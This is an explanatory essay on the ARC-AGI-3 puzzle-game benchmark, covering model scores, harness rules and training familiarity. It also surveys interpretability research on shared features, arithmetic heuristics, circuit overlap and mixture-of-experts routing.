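When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the organisers then studied 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one game like Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Chollet's lookup table would fail in the same way, by treating a new situation like the nearest stored one.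 In another game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one action turned a container and a second poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

Four months later, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 has since scored 100%. These scores depend heavily on the harness, and the organisers have changed their rule about harnesses since the launch.

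### Scores with and without a special harness

At first the official ranking excluded every harness made for the benchmark. A small program passed each picture to the model and carried its reply forward to the next turn. All models received the same short prompt, which told them only that they were playing a game and should win. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a special harness measures the intelligence of the people who designed it. To illustrate this, the organisers released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

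*ARC-AGI-3* also describes a test in which hired researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the harnesses were then tried on games the researchers had not seen. In a version of one unseen game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another, it scored 0% both ways. The paper concludes that success on known games does not carry over to new ones. But the harness did carry over to one of these two new games, so the results are better evidence that such a harness is unreliable than that it never transfers.

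In July OpenAI objected that the official program put its models at a disadvantage by discarding their private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings in its ordinary service, one that keeps the reasoning and one that compresses a long history instead of cutting it off. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, compared with an official score of 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, not three times as in the title, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

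The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet replied with a distinction that now shapes the rule. Harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remain off limits, but general settings that every customer can use are acceptable if the organisers report them clearly. ARC Prize, the nonprofit, now publishes separately labelled scores for a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness is the same for all companies and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses each company's own methods for keeping reasoning and compressing history. By default, neither gives the model any tools.

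| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't list the harness. The page's figures for the two models above it match their adapter scores, so Fable's figure is probably an adapter score too.

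The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same reasoning setting. It contains no strategy for any game, so the 36-point gain came from better memory of the model's own work. Human players also remember what they were just thinking, so results with the adapter are fairer to compare with theirs. Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should succeed with the standard harness too.

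Astra's notes help explain how it managed without a guide to the games. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it built its own domain-specific scaffolding for a maze game with guards, including one program that found a route and another that predicted the guards' movements.

Specialised systems still help weaker models a great deal. An ARC-AGI-3 contest that ended in December required systems that could run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team's entry at the halfway stage used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. In October, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 5.81% without a harness made for the test, although on a different set of private games. As with NVIDIA's olympiad system,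 specialisation gave a small model results that large general models reached without it.

### How new the games were

A high score on a new game is evidence of general ability only if the model has not trained on similar games. The earlier ARC puzzles, which are static grids of coloured cells rather than games, show how quickly a new format can become familiar. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC uses those codes, but the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or named the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones.

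Something similar may have happened with the games, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic's data contained.

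The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to limit the benefit of such practice by making the private games differ from the public ones. Stored answers to particular games are therefore a poor explanation for the performance of GPT-6 Astra and its successors. These models may instead have a broad skill at working out puzzle games, which might not help them learn an unfamiliar style of music or a new set of accounting rules. ARC Prize similarly cautions that the games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and definite goals.

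### How to look inside a network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can watch how it produces an answer. As a model processes a token, each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. A neuron is a unit that contributes one of those numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network to rewrite the activations as

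**a** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero at once, which makes the few active features easier to interpret. One feature might be active whenever a text mentions smallness, for example. A circuit is a group of features or neurons, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour.

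A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers test for an effect by subtracting *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ from the activations, letting the rest of the network run, and seeing what changes. They can also copy activity from one run into another. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, pairs each sum with versions that have different numbers. If copying one part's activity from an altered version into the original moves the answer towards that of the altered version, that part carries information the answer depends on.

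Findings of this kind may not hold beyond the model studied. In *MIB*, Llama and GPT-2 write a numerical answer as a single token, while Qwen and Gemma write it digit by digit, so a rule for choosing an entire number at once in Llama may have no counterpart in Gemma.

### Ideas shared between languages

The best-known evidence for shared mechanisms comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for opposites. Other features, specific to each language, determined which word the model produced.

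When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold". These results made the case much stronger, because a model with three separate vocabularies of opposites would not respond this way. Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, which suggests that sharing grows with model size.

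The experiment shows that Haiku can use one skill in several languages, but all three prompts asked for the same thing, so it doesn't show that Haiku uses one skill for different tasks, such as writing screenplays and making spreadsheets. The features were also quite specific. A feature for opposites, for example, is little help in writing music.

In a second experiment, closer to creative work, Haiku had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had been choosing the final word in advance and writing the line to lead up to it. Such planning would be useful for a proof or a program, but the experiment didn't test whether the model uses the same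 circuit for those tasks.

These examples are also among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

The strongest evidence for a patchwork inside the network comes from simple sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied several open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They looked for the neurons that mattered most when a model answered a short sum without written steps. They found that individual neurons followed simple rules, and they found no sign of the school method of adding columns and carrying. For example, one neuron in layer 30 favoured the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classed it as responding to results from 4 to 6 and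 results with the digits 005.

As a simplified example of how such rules combine, suppose the model has to add 47 and 36. One neuron raises the probability of every answer from 80 to 89, and another raises the probability of every answer that ends in 3. Neither neuron can add, but 83 is the only answer that both make more likely. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" because many rough rules contribute and their order doesn't matter. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a sum damaged the answer to that sum more than the answers to others, so the model was using those rules to produce its answers.

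Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a similar way. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one, so a model's account of its own method is poor evidence of the method it used.

The path for the last digit included a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. The same feature was active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicted the year of an academic journal from its volume number, which requires adding that number to the year the journal began. The feature is much narrower than a general ability to reason, but it is useful for text on any subject that requires such a sum. It is a good example of the small, widely useful skills in Thomson's model.

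A general method can also be built from narrow rules. People who do long multiplication on paper use memorised products such as 7 × 8, and the procedure is general because of how they combine them. Nikankin and colleagues studied answers given in one step, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use the same small rules inside a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

### Mathematics compared with language and code

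Comparisons between whole fields are rarer, and they have used fairly small models. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) identifies the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Some tasks were about grammar, and others required facts or reasoning. The circuits for the two groups overlapped little, which favours the view that these skills are separate. But the circuits for different grammar tasks also overlapped little, even though a circuit for one task could often partly perform another. Circuits that share few connections can evidently function similarly, so counting shared connections may underestimate how much the tasks have in common.

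In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove mathematical ability from several small models. They identified the weights that mattered for mathematics problems and deleted those that didn't also matter for ordinary language tasks. The models lost most of their ability to solve the problems but kept most of their general language ability. Some of what a model needs for mathematics is therefore separate from what it needs for language. The experiment can't show how much is shared, because the researchers spared every weight they found to be important for both.

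Neither study included fiction or music. A model that uses some of the same features for a program and a proof may be reasoning about both in the same way, or only handling the brackets and variable names that occur in both. To tell these apart, researchers could find a feature that is active when a model works backwards from a goal in mathematics, then switch it off while the model solves a mathematics problem, plans a program, and plots a scene. If the model got worse at all three while its grammar and spelling stayed the same, that would be good evidence of shared planning.

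### The "experts" in a mixture of experts

Many large models have parts known as experts, which gives the impression that they contain a biologist, a lawyer and a programmer. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several alternative blocks of weights instead of one, and a small component called a router picks a few blocks for each token. The output of such a layer is

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …,

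where *x* is the input for the token, each *E* is an expert, and each *g* is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it doesn't pick. This saves computation, because most of the model's weights stay idle for any given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in Golikov and colleagues' test, has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion at a time.

The router and the experts learn together from the same loss as the rest of the model, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. Developers usually add a penalty if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts. The model also chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so a single sentence about biology passes through many different experts.

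Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked at whether experts specialize by subject in Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, they report that the router distributed tokens in much the same way for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The distribution differed slightly only for a collection of artificial mathematics problems. Routing depended more clearly on the form of the text. For example, the spaces that indent a line of code tended to go to the same experts.

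Other designs do produce some specialisation by subject. OLMoE, a smaller open model, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found that some experts handled far more text from program code or scientific papers than an even spread would give, while the router spread ordinary web pages more evenly. Having many small experts lets the router separate kinds of text more finely. But the concentration of scientific papers in certain experts may reflect the papers' vocabulary and formula notation as much as any knowledge of science.
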